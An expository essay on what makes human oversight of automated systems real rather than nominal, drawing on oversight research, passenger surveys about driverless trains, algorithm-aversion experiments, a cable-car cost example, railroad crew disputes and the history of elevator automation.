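# Human presence and real oversight in automated systems

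## What separates a figurehead from an overseer

Human oversight of an automated system means that people watch what a machine does and correct it when it goes wrong. The phrase now appears mostly in discussions of artificial intelligence, but people stayed on beside automatic machines long before that. Attendants rode in elevators that no longer needed operators, staff still travel on trains that drive themselves, and caseworkers sign off on decisions that software has prepared. Often they stay at least partly because the public wants someone there.

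In the simplest case, a machine runs automatically and a person stands beside it because its users asked for one. If the machine does something wrong, that person might be able to stop it, call someone, or do nothing at all. A passenger, for example, usually cannot tell which by looking.

In the law article *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) separated two questions that earlier writing had run together: whether a human has a real say in an automated decision, and whether a human appears to have one. When the appearance remains but the real say is gone, they call it "skeuomorphic humanity", after the designers' word for a feature that outlasts its function, like the shutter click of a phone camera. One case is a chatbot that passes for a person. Another is a living person with no influence on the outcome, whom they call "no more than an ornamental aspect of the system's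 interface". Their example is a clerk at a motor vehicle office who tells a driver that the insurance card must be on paper, with no exceptions. The driver sees a person and expects that a good argument might work, but the clerk cannot bend the rule.

### The four parts of authority

*Presence* means that a person is in the vehicle, the building or the decision process, regardless of what they can do there. *Authority* means that the person has the power to stop or change what the machine does, and is able to use that power in practice. *Oversight* is watching the machine's work and correcting it. A *figurehead* is someone in a role that looks like oversight but carries no authority over the machine.

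Authority in this sense is more than a right written into a job description. It has four parts:

- information about what the machine is doing
- the time and skill to judge whether that is wrong
- the power to stop the machine or change what it does
- protection for using that power

An invented case shows why all four matter. Suppose a mountain town automates its cable car and keeps an attendant in the cabin because riders asked for one. The attendant is an overseer if a screen shows the wind speed and the cabin's sway about a minute before the exposed stretch of the line, if the attendant has learned what the numbers mean and can halt the cabin with a red button, and if the company accepts that being careful will cause a few needless stops.

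Removing any one of these conditions weakens the attendant's oversight, though riders still see the same uniform and red button. If the screen is dark, the attendant has no basis for deciding when to press the button. With two seconds' warning instead of a minute, or with no training, the attendant can see the numbers but can't make sense of them. If an engineer disconnects the button, the attendant can only watch the cabin swing. If the company docks a day's pay for every unnecessary stop, the attendant will let doubtful cases run, including some that turn out to be dangerous.

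Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person overseeing an AI system is effective only with causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions, meaning that the person wants to reduce the risk. They call the disconnected button a "pseudo-option". Time pressure, they argue, can undermine oversight in two ways. A few seconds may be too short to understand a warning, and nobody may manage to press an override that is available for only a split second. Self-control can fail through no fault of the person's. In their example, watching over a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders.

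That list covers protection only under intentions. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report after every override, and who doubt they could justify one, may leave a bad output alone. But protection is worth counting separately because employers decide what happens to overseers after an override, whereas overseers' intentions are partly up to them.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, takes a similar view. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) states that operators can use their power only if they do not fear consequences, whether open or implied. A follow-up for EU institutions, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), turns this view into yes-or-no items for managers. These include whether the task description states that the operator may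 override the system, whether there is a maximum workload per shift, and whether operators can halt the entire system when they suspect a wider fault, "without risk of reprisal or adverse consequences". The checklist is a self-assessment tool and not a legal test, but it largely overlaps with the four parts.

Real arrangements have failed on different parts. In 2020 the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and the external advisory group it had set up had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used a program that sorted job seekers into three categories, each with its own level of support. Advisers had the formal right to change a classification, but the other three parts were weak or missing. According to the EDPS, advisers had excessive workloads, too little training and outputs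 that were hard to assess, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019, is harder to classify. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices and, according to the EDPS, had in theory the power and understanding to override them. But performance targets rewarded volume, and many employees passed notices along without proper review. The EDPS treats this as a failure of intentions. It could equally count as a failure of protection, since management set the targets and a careful reviewer would have missed those targets.

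Information can be available to an overseer and still not help. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) asks whether the relevant signs reach the overseer, whether the overseer notices them, and whether the overseer reads them correctly. More information also takes longer to review. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes this problem for people supervising AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task over many steps. Someone who approves only the general plan cannot catch a mistake in a detail, while someone shown every action may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

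Real oversight takes substantial resources, which gives organisations a constant reason to skimp on it. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a study of policing, observes that oversight requires the same time, attention and expertise that the police hoped to save by adopting AI. An organisation that keeps the person but cuts the time creates what Gaube and colleagues call an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. Ben Green similarly argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that public policies create a false sense of security when they assume effective human oversight with little evidence that people can provide it.

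### Three kinds of retained role

Authority settles what a person can do to the machine. A separate question is what would be lost if the person went home.

In some jobs, the machine would stop without the attendant. A cable car, for example, might stay in the station until the attendant presses a departure button. In other jobs, the machine would carry on, but passengers would have no one to keep order, help a rider who cannot manage the step, or lead people down from a stranded cabin. These duties are real, but they are not oversight of the machine. In a third kind of job, the cabin leaves by itself, and the attendant has no tasks beyond being there and watching.

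A person in any of these jobs may or may not have authority. The attendant with the departure button could be pressing it whenever a lamp lights up, with no view of the line and no idea what the lamp means. The cable car depends completely on that attendant, who exercises no judgment. An attendant who leads evacuations has real power over the evacuation but may have no means of stopping the cabin. That attendant is not a figurehead as long as nobody presents the job as control of the machine. An attendant with no operating function and no other duties is a pure overseer if all four parts of authority are in place. Without them, the attendant is a figurehead if the company or the town points to the attendant as a safeguard.

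*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) gives a finer list of nine reasons why lawmakers might want a human in an automated process. Two come close to the ordinary meaning of oversight: correcting errors and acting as a backstop when the system fails. "Interface" roles, which link a system to its users, belong with the other duties. A "friction" role, which slows a process down, works most directly when the process has to wait for the person. But a "stand-in", who serves as proof that something has been done, and a "warm body", whose purpose is to preserve a job, need no power over anything. The same person often fills several of these roles at once. Crootof and colleagues also complain that policymakers rarely say which role they have in mind, and unless they do, nobody can tell whether adding the human worked.

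### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers and lawyers use *human in the loop* for someone who must act, for example by approving, before a process can finish. A *human on the loop* watches a process that runs by itself and can step in. Usage varies, and Crootof and colleagues deliberately count anyone who can intervene in an individual decision as in the loop, including people whom other writers would place on it.

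*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes a causal distinction between a person in the loop and a person on the loop, based on what happens if the person does nothing. If no output can take effect, the person is in the loop and works as a "gate", which the paper calls constitutive because the decision cannot come about without it. If the output goes ahead anyway, but the person could have prevented, modified or overridden it, the person is on the loop and works as a "switch", which the paper calls corrective.

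The test separates arrangements that look similar. A widely used scale of automation from 2000 puts a computer that acts if the human approves on the level next to one that gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. Baum and Laux treat this as a difference in kind rather than degree. If the human falls asleep, the system that needs approval halts, while the system with the veto window keeps going.

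One person can be in the loop and on the loop at once. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change but picks its own route around traffic. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, so the driver can only adjust its sensitivity beforehand, which Baum and Laux treat as a form of on-the-loop control. Someone who audits a system's logs every week is also on the loop, but with a delay, and can change the system's future behavior but not the decisions it has already made.

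Whether a system has a human in the loop depends on how one defines its task. Crootof and colleagues use the elevator as an example. No human has been in the loop for moving the car since elevators stopped having operators, but every passenger is in the loop if the task includes choosing the floor.

According to Baum and Laux, requiring a person to approve every output does not guarantee oversight. They define an overseer as someone systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor the process consciously and intervene where necessary, so as to reduce the risks from the AI substantially. A person can meet an approval requirement without looking at the outputs, understanding them, or being willing to refuse any. Someone who clicks "approve" on everything therefore provides no oversight, even though the process cannot continue without them. Conversely, a person on the loop who watches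 all day and never touches the controls may be overseeing well, provided they would have stopped a bad output had one appeared. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) has since adopted both the taxonomy and this conclusion.

They go further and place all oversight on the loop. They argue that a person whose action the process needs is an actor inside it, while an overseer supervises it from outside.

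*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) ranks the positions the other way round, calling in-the-loop control the "strongest and slowest" model. The argument for this ranking is that an attentive approver stops a bad output before it takes effect, whereas a person on the loop has to stay vigilant, and vigilance decays. Lawmakers have also used gates as safeguards. A draft of the EU's AI Act required two people to confirm certain biometric identifications before anyone acted on them, which Crootof and colleagues read as a way of blocking action on a false match. If one of the two spots the error and refuses to confirm it, that refusal seems to count as oversight even though it happened at a gate.

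Baum and Laux anticipate something like this and reply that one person can hold both roles, approving as part of the process and overseeing it in a second capacity. Gaube and colleagues, including Baum and Laux, describe a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool but also overrides its mistakes and reports the pattern to others. Such overlap is becoming common because AI agents ask their own users for approval as they work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) is about this blurring of user and overseer. Baum and Laux regard the overlap as a design problem because the person who runs a process may have conflicting interests and is exposed to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. They recommend adding an independent overseer at another level to review patterns across many decisions.

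The reply preserves the taxonomy, but it makes the stronger claim largely a matter of wording, because the attentive approver now counts as an overseer. The narrower claim still holds, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concedes it, noting that in-the-loop control "degrades into rubber-stamping" when the volume is high. A required approval gives a person one of the four parts of authority, the power to refuse. The person must get the information, the time and skill, and the protection from elsewhere.

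## What people ask for when they ask for a human

Some passengers want a driver's cab even on a train that has no driver. In July 2014, students and professors at a rail summer school in Britain filled in a paper questionnaire about driverless trains. 93% of the women and 72% of the men said such a train should still have a driver's room. The researchers called the room "fake" because nobody would need it to run the train.

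The percentages represent 26 of the 36 men and 13 of the 14 women in a sample of 50 people from ten countries. Even if the sample had been random, the true shares could range from about 56% to 84% for men and from 69% to 99% for women. These ranges overlap, and the gap between the sexes may be chance. The answers do show that many people with some knowledge of railways wanted a driver's cab even though no driver would use it, and that fear was not the main reason. About 64% said driverless trains did not worry them, and 60% would take either kind of train.

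Researchers put similar questions to an online panel in Sydney in June 2016, while the state was building Australia's first unattended metro line, and analysed 219 answers. More than 60% of people who rode the existing trains at least once a month wanted to keep the cab, as did more than 60% of the others. Of the regular riders, 43% called the driver very important, compared with 71% of the others. *Acceptability of Autonomous Trains in Europe*, by Borsci, Kusumastuti and colleagues, describes the cab in the Sydney survey as a visible backup with no practical purpose. But some respondents may have had a practical purpose in mind, such as letting someone drive a broken-down train out of a tunnel.

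### Accepting a train and preferring it

Surveys of unattended trains seem to contradict one another because they ask different questions. *A survey on the acceptance of unattended trains* (Morast, Voß and colleagues, 2023), which surveyed 530 respondents in Germany online, found that people generally accept these trains and that many would ride them. Borsci and colleagues surveyed 519 people in 23 European countries between May and September 2025, and only 7% chose the unattended train.

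The European respondents read descriptions of four grades of automation and picked the one they wanted. The largest group, 47%, chose a train that drives itself with an attendant aboard. Another 36% chose a train that largely drives itself with a driver in the cab, and 10% wanted more manual driving than that. People who prefer an attended train may still be willing to ride an unattended one. On average, the same respondents mildly agreed that they would use driverless trains regularly, at 3.5 on a five-point scale. The paper's recommendations nevertheless treat the 7% who chose full automation as the share of people who accept it, although the question only measured preference.

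A German Aerospace Center (DLR) study of more than 1,500 people, reported in *Autonomous rail transport* (2026), shows how much the wording matters. According to DLR's *Support for and acceptance of GoA3+ in passenger rail transport*, 53% would not object to driverless trains on suburban lines, but only 22% would actively prefer them. For long-distance trains, the shares fell to 36% and 13%.

The European survey better separates the wish for a driver from the wish for other staff. Asked who should drive, 53% did not mind, 35% wanted a human and 12% wanted the machine. Respondents also gave an attendant "able to drive the train if needed" an average importance of 3.95 out of 5, so many people who can do without a driver still want somebody aboard. Putting that attendant in the driver's cab made no real difference, at 3.89.

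This comes close to a request for authority, because the respondents were rating a person who could take over from the machine. But nobody rated an attendant who could not drive, so we can't tell how much of the score reflects the person's skill and how much their company. The sample was also skewed. About 61% of respondents were men, nearly half lived in Southern Europe, and most were paid members of an online panel, who answered some questions differently from the volunteers.

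### Breakdowns, crime and help

People who want staff on a train may be afraid of the machine, afraid of other passengers, or worried that nobody will help them. An attendant needs different powers in each case.

Of the fears people report, technical failure is the one that calls for a person with authority over the machine. Morast and colleagues found that people worried about cyberattacks. Borsci and colleagues found the same worry, which their respondents rated at 3.55 out of 5, though those respondents were close to neutral on whether unattended trains are dangerous. Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026), which draws on the European survey, lists safety, staff absence, reliability and cybersecurity as the concerns behind the low acceptance of unattended trains. An attendant who cannot stop or drive the train can do little about a software fault or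 an intruder in the control system.

In *Benefits and Challenges of Integration of High-Capacity Autonomous Buses*, Seredynski, Nielsen and colleagues (2023) separated crime from the risk of a crash in two sets of bus experiments. In the first set, 22 people rode a full-sized automated bus around a Swedish test course with nobody behind the wheel, and most found its driving trustworthy. In the second, 51 people rode a bus whose driver sat hidden behind dark plexiglass and curtains, and only one suspected that the bus wasn't driving itself.

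Nearly all of the second group said they would use such buses, and only 3.7% listed lower safety among the drawbacks. Yet 43% saw a greater risk of violence or theft without a driver, and 69% expected emergencies to be harder to handle. The contrast is probably smaller than it looks, since the 3.7% comes from a list of drawbacks and the other figures come from direct questions, and people tend to express more worry when asked directly. In group discussions, participants thought a link to a control centre would be enough by day but not for someone riding alone at night. Only three people tested riding alone, one of them at night.

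Fear after dark does not depend on automation. Passagerpulsen (2022), a Danish passenger organisation, cites a 2016 survey in which 98% of English rail passengers felt safe on a daytime journey and 64% after dark. Those trains had drivers, so a driver in the cab was evidently not enough to reassure everyone. A person whom passengers can see might help. Railway Technology, a trade publication, makes this case for train guards, noting that police cannot easily reach a train between stations. A guard does not need access to the controls to deter an assault.

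People who are likely to need help want it most. Schnücker, Quante and Voß surveyed 942 people for *Perceived risks and benefits of automation in heavy rail* and found that demand for staff was highest among passengers with reduced mobility and lowest among people who had already used automated transport. Visually impaired passengers in the bus experiments feared that they would not have time to get off without a driver to notice them. In DLR's study, many passengers asked who would help on the spot when something went wrong.

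In interviews by Lemonnier and colleagues, summarised by Borsci and colleagues, 30 French passengers gave the most detailed account of what people would miss. They connected the absence of staff with abandonment and vulnerability, especially in a medical emergency. They also distrusted remote supervisors, suspecting that a person in a distant control room would be less engaged, might be watching several trains at once, and could misread what was happening aboard. These doubts concern information, time and attention, which authority depends on. People can evidently raise such doubts when the overseer is out of sight, but it is unknown whether they would have the same doubts about an attendant standing beside them, because the surveys did not cover this.

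### Who should make an AI decision

A Swiss survey comes closest to measuring how much human control people want over decisions made by AI. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed 1,514 people in early 2022 and another 1,488 in the summer of 2023, both samples representative of Swiss adults. They asked for the best way to make each of seven decisions, including granting a loan, diagnosing a patient and releasing a prisoner. The table gives the average shares across all seven.

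| Best way to make the decision | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides independently | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI decides, but a human always checks and intervenes if necessary | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| A human decides, with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| Only a human decides, without AI | 18.0% | 25.5% |

Only a small minority would leave the decision to the machine, and that share did not change significantly. The clearest change was that more people wanted to exclude AI altogether. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and Baumann and colleagues associate the shift with the AI boom that followed, though two surveys cannot rule out other causes. The averages also hide large differences. In 2023 about 40% wanted only humans to decide on hiring, diagnosis, ending a therapy or releasing a prisoner, and about 3% would let AI end a patient's therapy without oversight.

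If we take their answers literally, these people asked for a human with authority. The human in the second row always checks and steps in when necessary, and the human in the third row makes the decision. But the survey had no option for a human who approves whatever the AI produces, so it cannot show whether people would notice or mind getting one.

Experiments have also studied this question by giving people different amounts of control. In the best-known, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), participants earned money for accurate forecasts and could rely on their own judgment or on an imperfect algorithm. They were much more willing to use the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even when the researchers severely restricted the changes. The size of the permitted change made little difference, which suggests that people wanted some control rather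 than a lot of it.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 280 people who had to predict hourly bicycle rentals. The model was off by about 80 bikes on average. Of the participants who could not change its predictions, 51.1% chose to use it, compared with 73.9% of those who could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bikes. Showing participants how the model weighted temperature, time of day and other factors had no significant effect on their choice. However, average demand was 190 bikes, so an adjustment of 50 was substantial. A third group could change the predictions freely but never had to choose whether to use the model, so the replication does not show whether more control leads more people to choose it.

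The average error was 128 bikes among participants offered the fixed model, 110 among those offered the adjustable one and 100 among those who could change the predictions freely. The last two figures do not differ significantly. Errors fell mainly because more people used the model. The average participant in every group still did worse than the model alone.

A small say can therefore make people accept a machine, but they may not use it to catch the machine's mistakes. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) had 292 people choose between recommendations from an algorithm and from an equally accurate human. Participants preferred the algorithm 66% of the time, and the chance to monitor and adjust the recommendations raised that preference by 7 percentage points. But they were less likely to intervene when a recommendation was among the least accurate, and the arrangement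 lowered overall accuracy. This is consistent with the bicycle experiment, where the chance to make adjustments drew people away from their own weaker forecasts. Sele and Chugunova's participants had no accuracy to gain by switching to the algorithm, because the human alternative was just as good.

In these experiments, the participants held the control themselves. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) has the same limitation. Its participants played a game with an AI partner and rated it as more predictable and more effective when they could set its behavior. A train passenger or a loan applicant, by contrast, wants a stranger to have control. An experiment on that demand would have to vary what the stranger can do and compare what people expect from a powerless attendant and from a capable one.

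Politicians have made this demand in its strongest form. On November 30, 2026, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in a piece published by his office as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement that covers human oversight, among other things. "Control" means more than presence, but the word doesn't specify which humans would have it or what they could stop. A government could respond by requiring that a person be present, or that the person be able to act. Officials can check compliance with the first requirement far more easily.

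### Why presence is easier to win than authority

Riders in a cable car can see whether an attendant is in the cabin, but not whether the attendant has any authority over the machine. On a normal day, an attendant with full authority or none stands by the door and does nothing to the machine. The difference appears only when something goes wrong, and most riders will never be aboard when it does. Someone whose loan application is rejected knows even less. The letter may include a reviewer's name, but it will not show whether the reviewer spent ten minutes or ten seconds on the file.

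This gives a provider a reason to supply only what people can see. In an invented example, keeping attendants costs the cable car company 100,000 euros a year. Giving them authority, along with working instruments, training and the extra stops that result, costs another 60,000. Riders like to see an attendant and pay 120,000 more in fares when one is there, whatever the attendant can do. The table shows the company's gain or loss in thousands of euros. The last column adds an expected penalty of 70,000 for running the line without an attendant who has authority, based on a fine of 350,000 and a 20% chance of inspection in any year.

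| What the company provides | Cost | Extra fares | Result without penalty | Result with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attendant | 0 | 0 | 0 | −70 |
| Attendant without authority | 100 | 120 | +20 | −50 |
| Attendant with authority | 160 | 120 | −40 | −40 |

Without a penalty, the company keeps an attendant but gives them no authority, because that authority would cost 60,000 and bring in nothing. It will grant the authority only if the expected penalty for withholding it exceeds 60,000. With a 20% chance of inspection, the fine must therefore exceed 300,000, assuming the inspector always finds the fault. An inspector who only counts attendants will never find it. If inspectors test the equipment but miss half of the faults, the fine must exceed 600,000.

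Which cabins the town fines matters as much as the size of the fine. If it fines only cabins with a powerless attendant, and not empty ones, the company can avoid the fine by removing the attendant, which is cheaper than giving the attendant authority. A powerless attendant earns the company just 20,000, so it will remove the attendant once the expected penalty passes that amount, which happens when the fine passes 100,000. A fine of 150,000 would then leave riders with neither an attendant nor an overseer.

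Publicity could achieve some of what a fine does. If riders could verify that an attendant had authority and would pay over 60,000 more for it, the company would provide it without a fine. But the company has little reason to tell riders when an attendant lacks authority. Riders who knew might value the attendant at only 90,000, and the post would no longer pay for itself.

A company that expects to pay for injuries also has its own reason to want an attendant who can prevent them. If giving the attendant authority saved more than 60,000 a year in damages, the company would do it without being asked. The problem is therefore worst where failures are rare, where victims cannot trace the harm to the missing authority, or where someone other than the provider bears the cost. Many automated decisions fit that description, since a person wrongly turned down by an algorithm may never learn of the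 mistake.

Two older theories reach a similar conclusion without assuming such a calculating provider. In *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), the American political scientist Murray Edelman argued that small, organised groups often obtain tangible benefits from politics, while the large, unorganised public receives symbols of protection, such as a stern statute or an agency with a reassuring name. The public then stops pressing, even if officials barely enforce the statute. By this account, a rule that puts an attendant in every cabin could end the protest regardless of what the attendant can do. The theory is hard to test, because riders who wanted company on a dark evening would also stop protesting once they had an attendant, without having been fooled.

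In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt offices, job titles and procedures because society expects them, and because having them brings legitimacy and resources. Meyer and Rowan called such structure myth and ceremony. If it gets in the way of the daily work, organisations loosen the connection between the structure and the work, and avoid inspecting too closely. Without anyone lying, a bank could create a post of "AI decision reviewer" in this way, fill it with a conscientious person and never check whether the reviews change anything.

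The theories differ on where to look for evidence. Edelman's suggests that public pressure will fade once the post exists, while Meyer and Rowan's suggests that the organisation will record how many cases its reviewers sign but not how many errors they catch.

### Organised workers as a rival explanation

All of this assumes that humans hold these posts because the public asks for them. The posts may instead survive mainly because workers who would lose their jobs protect them through unions, contracts and friendly legislators. Crootof and colleagues' "warm body", a person kept in the process to preserve a job, would then be the typical case.

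American railroads are the classic example. On a steam locomotive, the fireman fed the fire and watched the boiler. A diesel locomotive has no fire to feed, but in 1937 the firemen's union and the major railroads agreed that most diesels would carry a fireman anyway. Some states required the same thing through full-crew laws, which set a train's minimum crew. Arkansas's steam-age law for long freight trains required an engineer, a fireman, a conductor and three brakemen.

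The union argued that firemen made trains safer because they watched the side of the track that the engineer could not see well and could take over if the engineer collapsed. The railroads called the job featherbedding, meaning pay for unneeded work. In 1963 Congress imposed arbitration to prevent a national strike, and the arbitrators allowed the railroads to eliminate about 90% of firemen's posts in freight and yard service. State crew laws remained in force after the arbitration. The US Supreme Court upheld the Arkansas laws in 1968, in *Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen v. Chicago, Rock Island & Pacific Railroad*. A lower court had found that the laws no longer did much for safety, but the justices left it to the legislature to weigh safety against cost.

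Firemen kept their jobs on diesel locomotives for decades mainly because they had a union that could strike and lobby. The need to reassure passengers cannot explain the jobs on freight trains, which carry no passengers. When the question reached the public, voters sided against the crew laws in at least two states, California in 1964 and Washington in 1966. Those votes are imperfect evidence of what people wanted, since the railroads campaigned for repeal.

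Suppose that in the cable car example riders value the attendant at only 80,000, so the post loses 20,000 a year. If removing the attendants would cause a strike costing 30,000, the company keeps them. Neither the riders' fares nor the strike threat in this example depends on whether the attendants can stop the cabin.

The rival explanation does not cover every case. Loan applicants and patients have no union bargaining for human reviewers, yet most of the Swiss respondents wanted a human in the decision. Concern for jobs also doesn't seem to explain the wish for a driver's cab in 2014, since 62% of that small sample thought drivers could retrain for other work. In passenger vehicles, workers' interest in keeping their jobs and passengers' wish for company are hard to separate because they reinforce each other. Workers who campaign to keep their jobs appeal to passengers' fears, as the union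 did in the later dispute over New York's subway elevators, and passengers who want company gain the support of a union with lawyers and a strike fund.

The timing of an attendant post's disappearance can help show whether public demand or the workers kept it in place. If public demand did, the post should become easier to cut as riders get used to the machine, which would fit Schnücker and colleagues' finding that people with experience of automated transport want staff the least. If the workers did, the post should last until they lose their bargaining power or accept compensation, even if riders have become comfortable with the machine.

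## How elevator controls took over the operator's decisions

Engineers had automated most of an elevator operator's job long before New York's elevator strike of 1945 and the arguments over passengers' fear of riding alone. They did it one task at a time over about forty years, so an operator's authority in any given year depended on which tasks the controls had already taken over.

### The manual car

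In older hydraulic elevators, the operator pulled a rope that ran through the car, down to go up and up to go down. Faster cars had a lever or a wheel instead. Swingle (1910) explained in *Elevators Hydraulic & Electric*, a handbook for engineers and operators, that the car ran faster the further the operator moved the lever from its central position. To stop at a floor, the operator had to bring the lever back at the right moment. Moving it back too quickly at high speed could stop the car with a violent jerk.

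The operator also chose the direction, decided which waiting passengers to stop for, and worked the doors. The operator had little time to think about these decisions. In Elevator World's *Elevator Car Equipment in the Early 20th Century*, the architectural historian Lee Gray describes a 1913 equipment catalogue offering a lamp that flashed when the car was a floor and a half away from a waiting passenger. With 12-foot storeys, a car running at 600 feet a minute covers that distance in 1.8 seconds. Within that distance the operator had to notice the lamp, work out where the car was, and stop it.

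Even manual elevators limited the effects of the operator's mistakes. The electric models in Swingle's handbook fed current to the motor gradually to prevent a jolt at the start. The operator still drove the car between the end floors, but switches at the top and bottom of the shaft slowed and stopped it even if the operator left the lever at full speed. Clamps gripped the guide rails if the car ran too fast.

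### Push buttons for untrained riders

The first elevators without operators went into private houses and small apartment buildings. Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, a series by Gray, begins with a patent that the Boston engineer John H. Clark filed in 1886. Clark's car had one button for up and one for down. The rider had to hold a button until the car reached the right floor and let go, so stopping still depended on the rider's judgment.

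In 1891 Andrew Coyle of Washington, D.C., proposed elevator controls with a button for each floor. A single press sent the car up or down to that floor, and a metal band that moved in step with the car tripped a switch to stop it, so the rider only had to choose a destination.

John Ihlder, an engineer at the elevator manufacturer Otis, refined this system in patents he filed in 1897. Heavy loads and high speeds made it hard to stop a car at an exact point, so Ihlder's mechanism slowed the car before it reached the floor. An open door broke the circuit and kept the car from moving, while a stop button let the rider halt it anywhere. According to Elevator World, Otis advertised the result as "so simple a child can operate the car with entire safety".

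The Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia engineering and science society, examined one of these elevators in 1902. Its committee thought that elevators with attendants were comparatively simple to design, because "a great deal can be left to the discretion of the operator". When riders were untrained and nobody was nearby to correct mistakes, the designers had to provide for every combination of buttons and doors in advance. A house elevator of 1902 could therefore be more automatic than one in a skyscraper.

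The push-button elevator was not used in tall buildings because, as Gray explains, it answered only one call at a time and could reliably stop level with a floor only at fairly low speeds.

### Levelling, speed and the choice of stops

Otis solved the levelling problem with a second, slower machine. Elevator World's *The Royal Institution's Micro Leveling Elevator* quotes a 1931 description by the engineer Frederick Hymans, in which the main machine carried the car between floors and, shortly before the stop, an auxiliary machine took over the load and brought the car slowly to the landing. Otis Elevator Company's *Company Centenary* dates the invention to 1915. Gray puts it in the early 1920s, perhaps because the first users were Navy mine-layers and wartime Army bases.

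Automatic stopping also allowed higher speeds. According to Otis's company history, elevators in early skyscrapers could run faster than an operator could control, so their speed stayed at 600 or 700 feet a minute. With Signal Control, which Otis introduced in 1924, nobody had to read "blurred floor numbers" from a moving car, and cars could stop accurately from twice the speed. Otis had a commercial interest in this account, and the law also limited speeds. In April 1931 Popular Science reported that New York still limited elevators to 700 feet a minute, although the new Empire State Building had cars designed for up to 1,200.

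Machines took over the choice of stops in two steps, beginning with the signals. In 1893, an inventor named Herzog sought a patent for a call system that displayed each passenger's call in every car. The operator who meant to answer it tapped a switch, which cleared the call and alerted the passenger. A newer system in an insurance building in Hartford, Connecticut, lit the signal lamps and cleared the calls as the cars moved. In the patent ruling *Elevator Supplies Co. v. Boedtcher*, federal judge Bodine (1924) treated this as the difference between manual and automatic control, writing that under Herzog's system "everything depended upon the judgment and action of the conductor".

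But the Hartford operators still drove their cars and could pass a waiting passenger. An operator could even move the control handle off and on again to erase the call without stopping. Signal Control removed this discretion over ordinary stops. Once a passenger pressed a hall button, the next available car going the right way stopped at that floor automatically.

### The three Otis designs of 1925

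Three Otis engineers, David Lindquist, Edward Dunn and David Larson, filed patents in 1925 for three versions of an automatic elevator, according to Gray's account in Elevator World.

In the version they filed in February, an operator pressed floor buttons for the passengers, opened and closed the doors, and started the car. The car then stopped by itself at the chosen floors and wherever someone was waiting to travel in the same direction. Steel tapes attached to the car drove a selector beside the main motor. The selector tracked the car's position and connected the car to the right floor switches. When several cars were running, only one answered each call. Cams automatically reversed the car's direction at the top and bottom of the shaft.

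In May they filed a version without an operator. Passengers opened the car doors and chose their own floors, and a switch under the floor detected their weight. If passengers in a ten-storey building got off at the second, fourth and fifth floors, the empty car continued to the tenth, reversed, and returned to the first floor to wait. One car handled light traffic, and others joined it as demand grew.

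The department store version, also from May, stopped at every floor, so nobody had to choose one. The operator started the car, worked the doors, and had time at each stop to announce what was for sale there. The announcements may have been the part of the job shoppers noticed most, but they had nothing to do with controlling the elevator.

The operatorless version shows that by 1925 Otis engineers could design a car that ran its whole trip without an operator, but not that a skyscraper could have managed without operators. According to Gray, buildings with heavy traffic typically did not use the passenger-operated system, and the number of switches in the attended car suggests that the engineers were reluctant to remove the operator from large buildings with fast elevators.

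### Which switches gave real authority

The operator in the February design had the following controls. The last column judges how much authority each one gave.

| Control | What it did | Authority it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Safety switch | Cut power to the main motor and braked the car to a stop | Strong: the operator could stop the car after seeing or hearing trouble inside |
| Emergency switch, behind glass | Let the car run with its doors open, for example in a fire | Strong, but only in rare cases |
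| Non-stop switch | Sent the car past waiting passengers to the end of its run | Real: the operator could see when the car was full |
| Reversing handwheel | Changed the car's direction after a stop | Real, if the operator knew where people were waiting |
| Starting lever | Worked the doors and started the car | Real: the operator could wait for someone in the doorway |
| Slow-speed switch | Halved the speed to adjust the spacing between cars | Weak: the operator could not see the other cars |
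| Auxiliary motor switch | Moved the car with the levelling motor if the main motor failed | Limited to a breakdown |
| Light switch | Controlled the lights in the car | None over movement |

With these controls, the operator still had a real role. The operator was in the loop at each departure, because the car did not leave until the operator moved the lever, and on the loop during the trip.

But the operatorless car also had the most important switch, the safety switch, which any passenger could use. An operator knew the car well and was responsible for watching it, whereas a passenger might not know the switch was there or might expect someone else to use it. The non-stop switch gave the operator a more distinctive power, because the floor sensor in the operatorless car could detect that people were aboard but not whether there was room for more.

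The attended car also had a panel showing which hall buttons people had pressed and which way they wanted to go. An operator thinking of reversing the car or running non-stop could have used it to see who would be left waiting, though it seemed redundant to Gray because the car stopped automatically.

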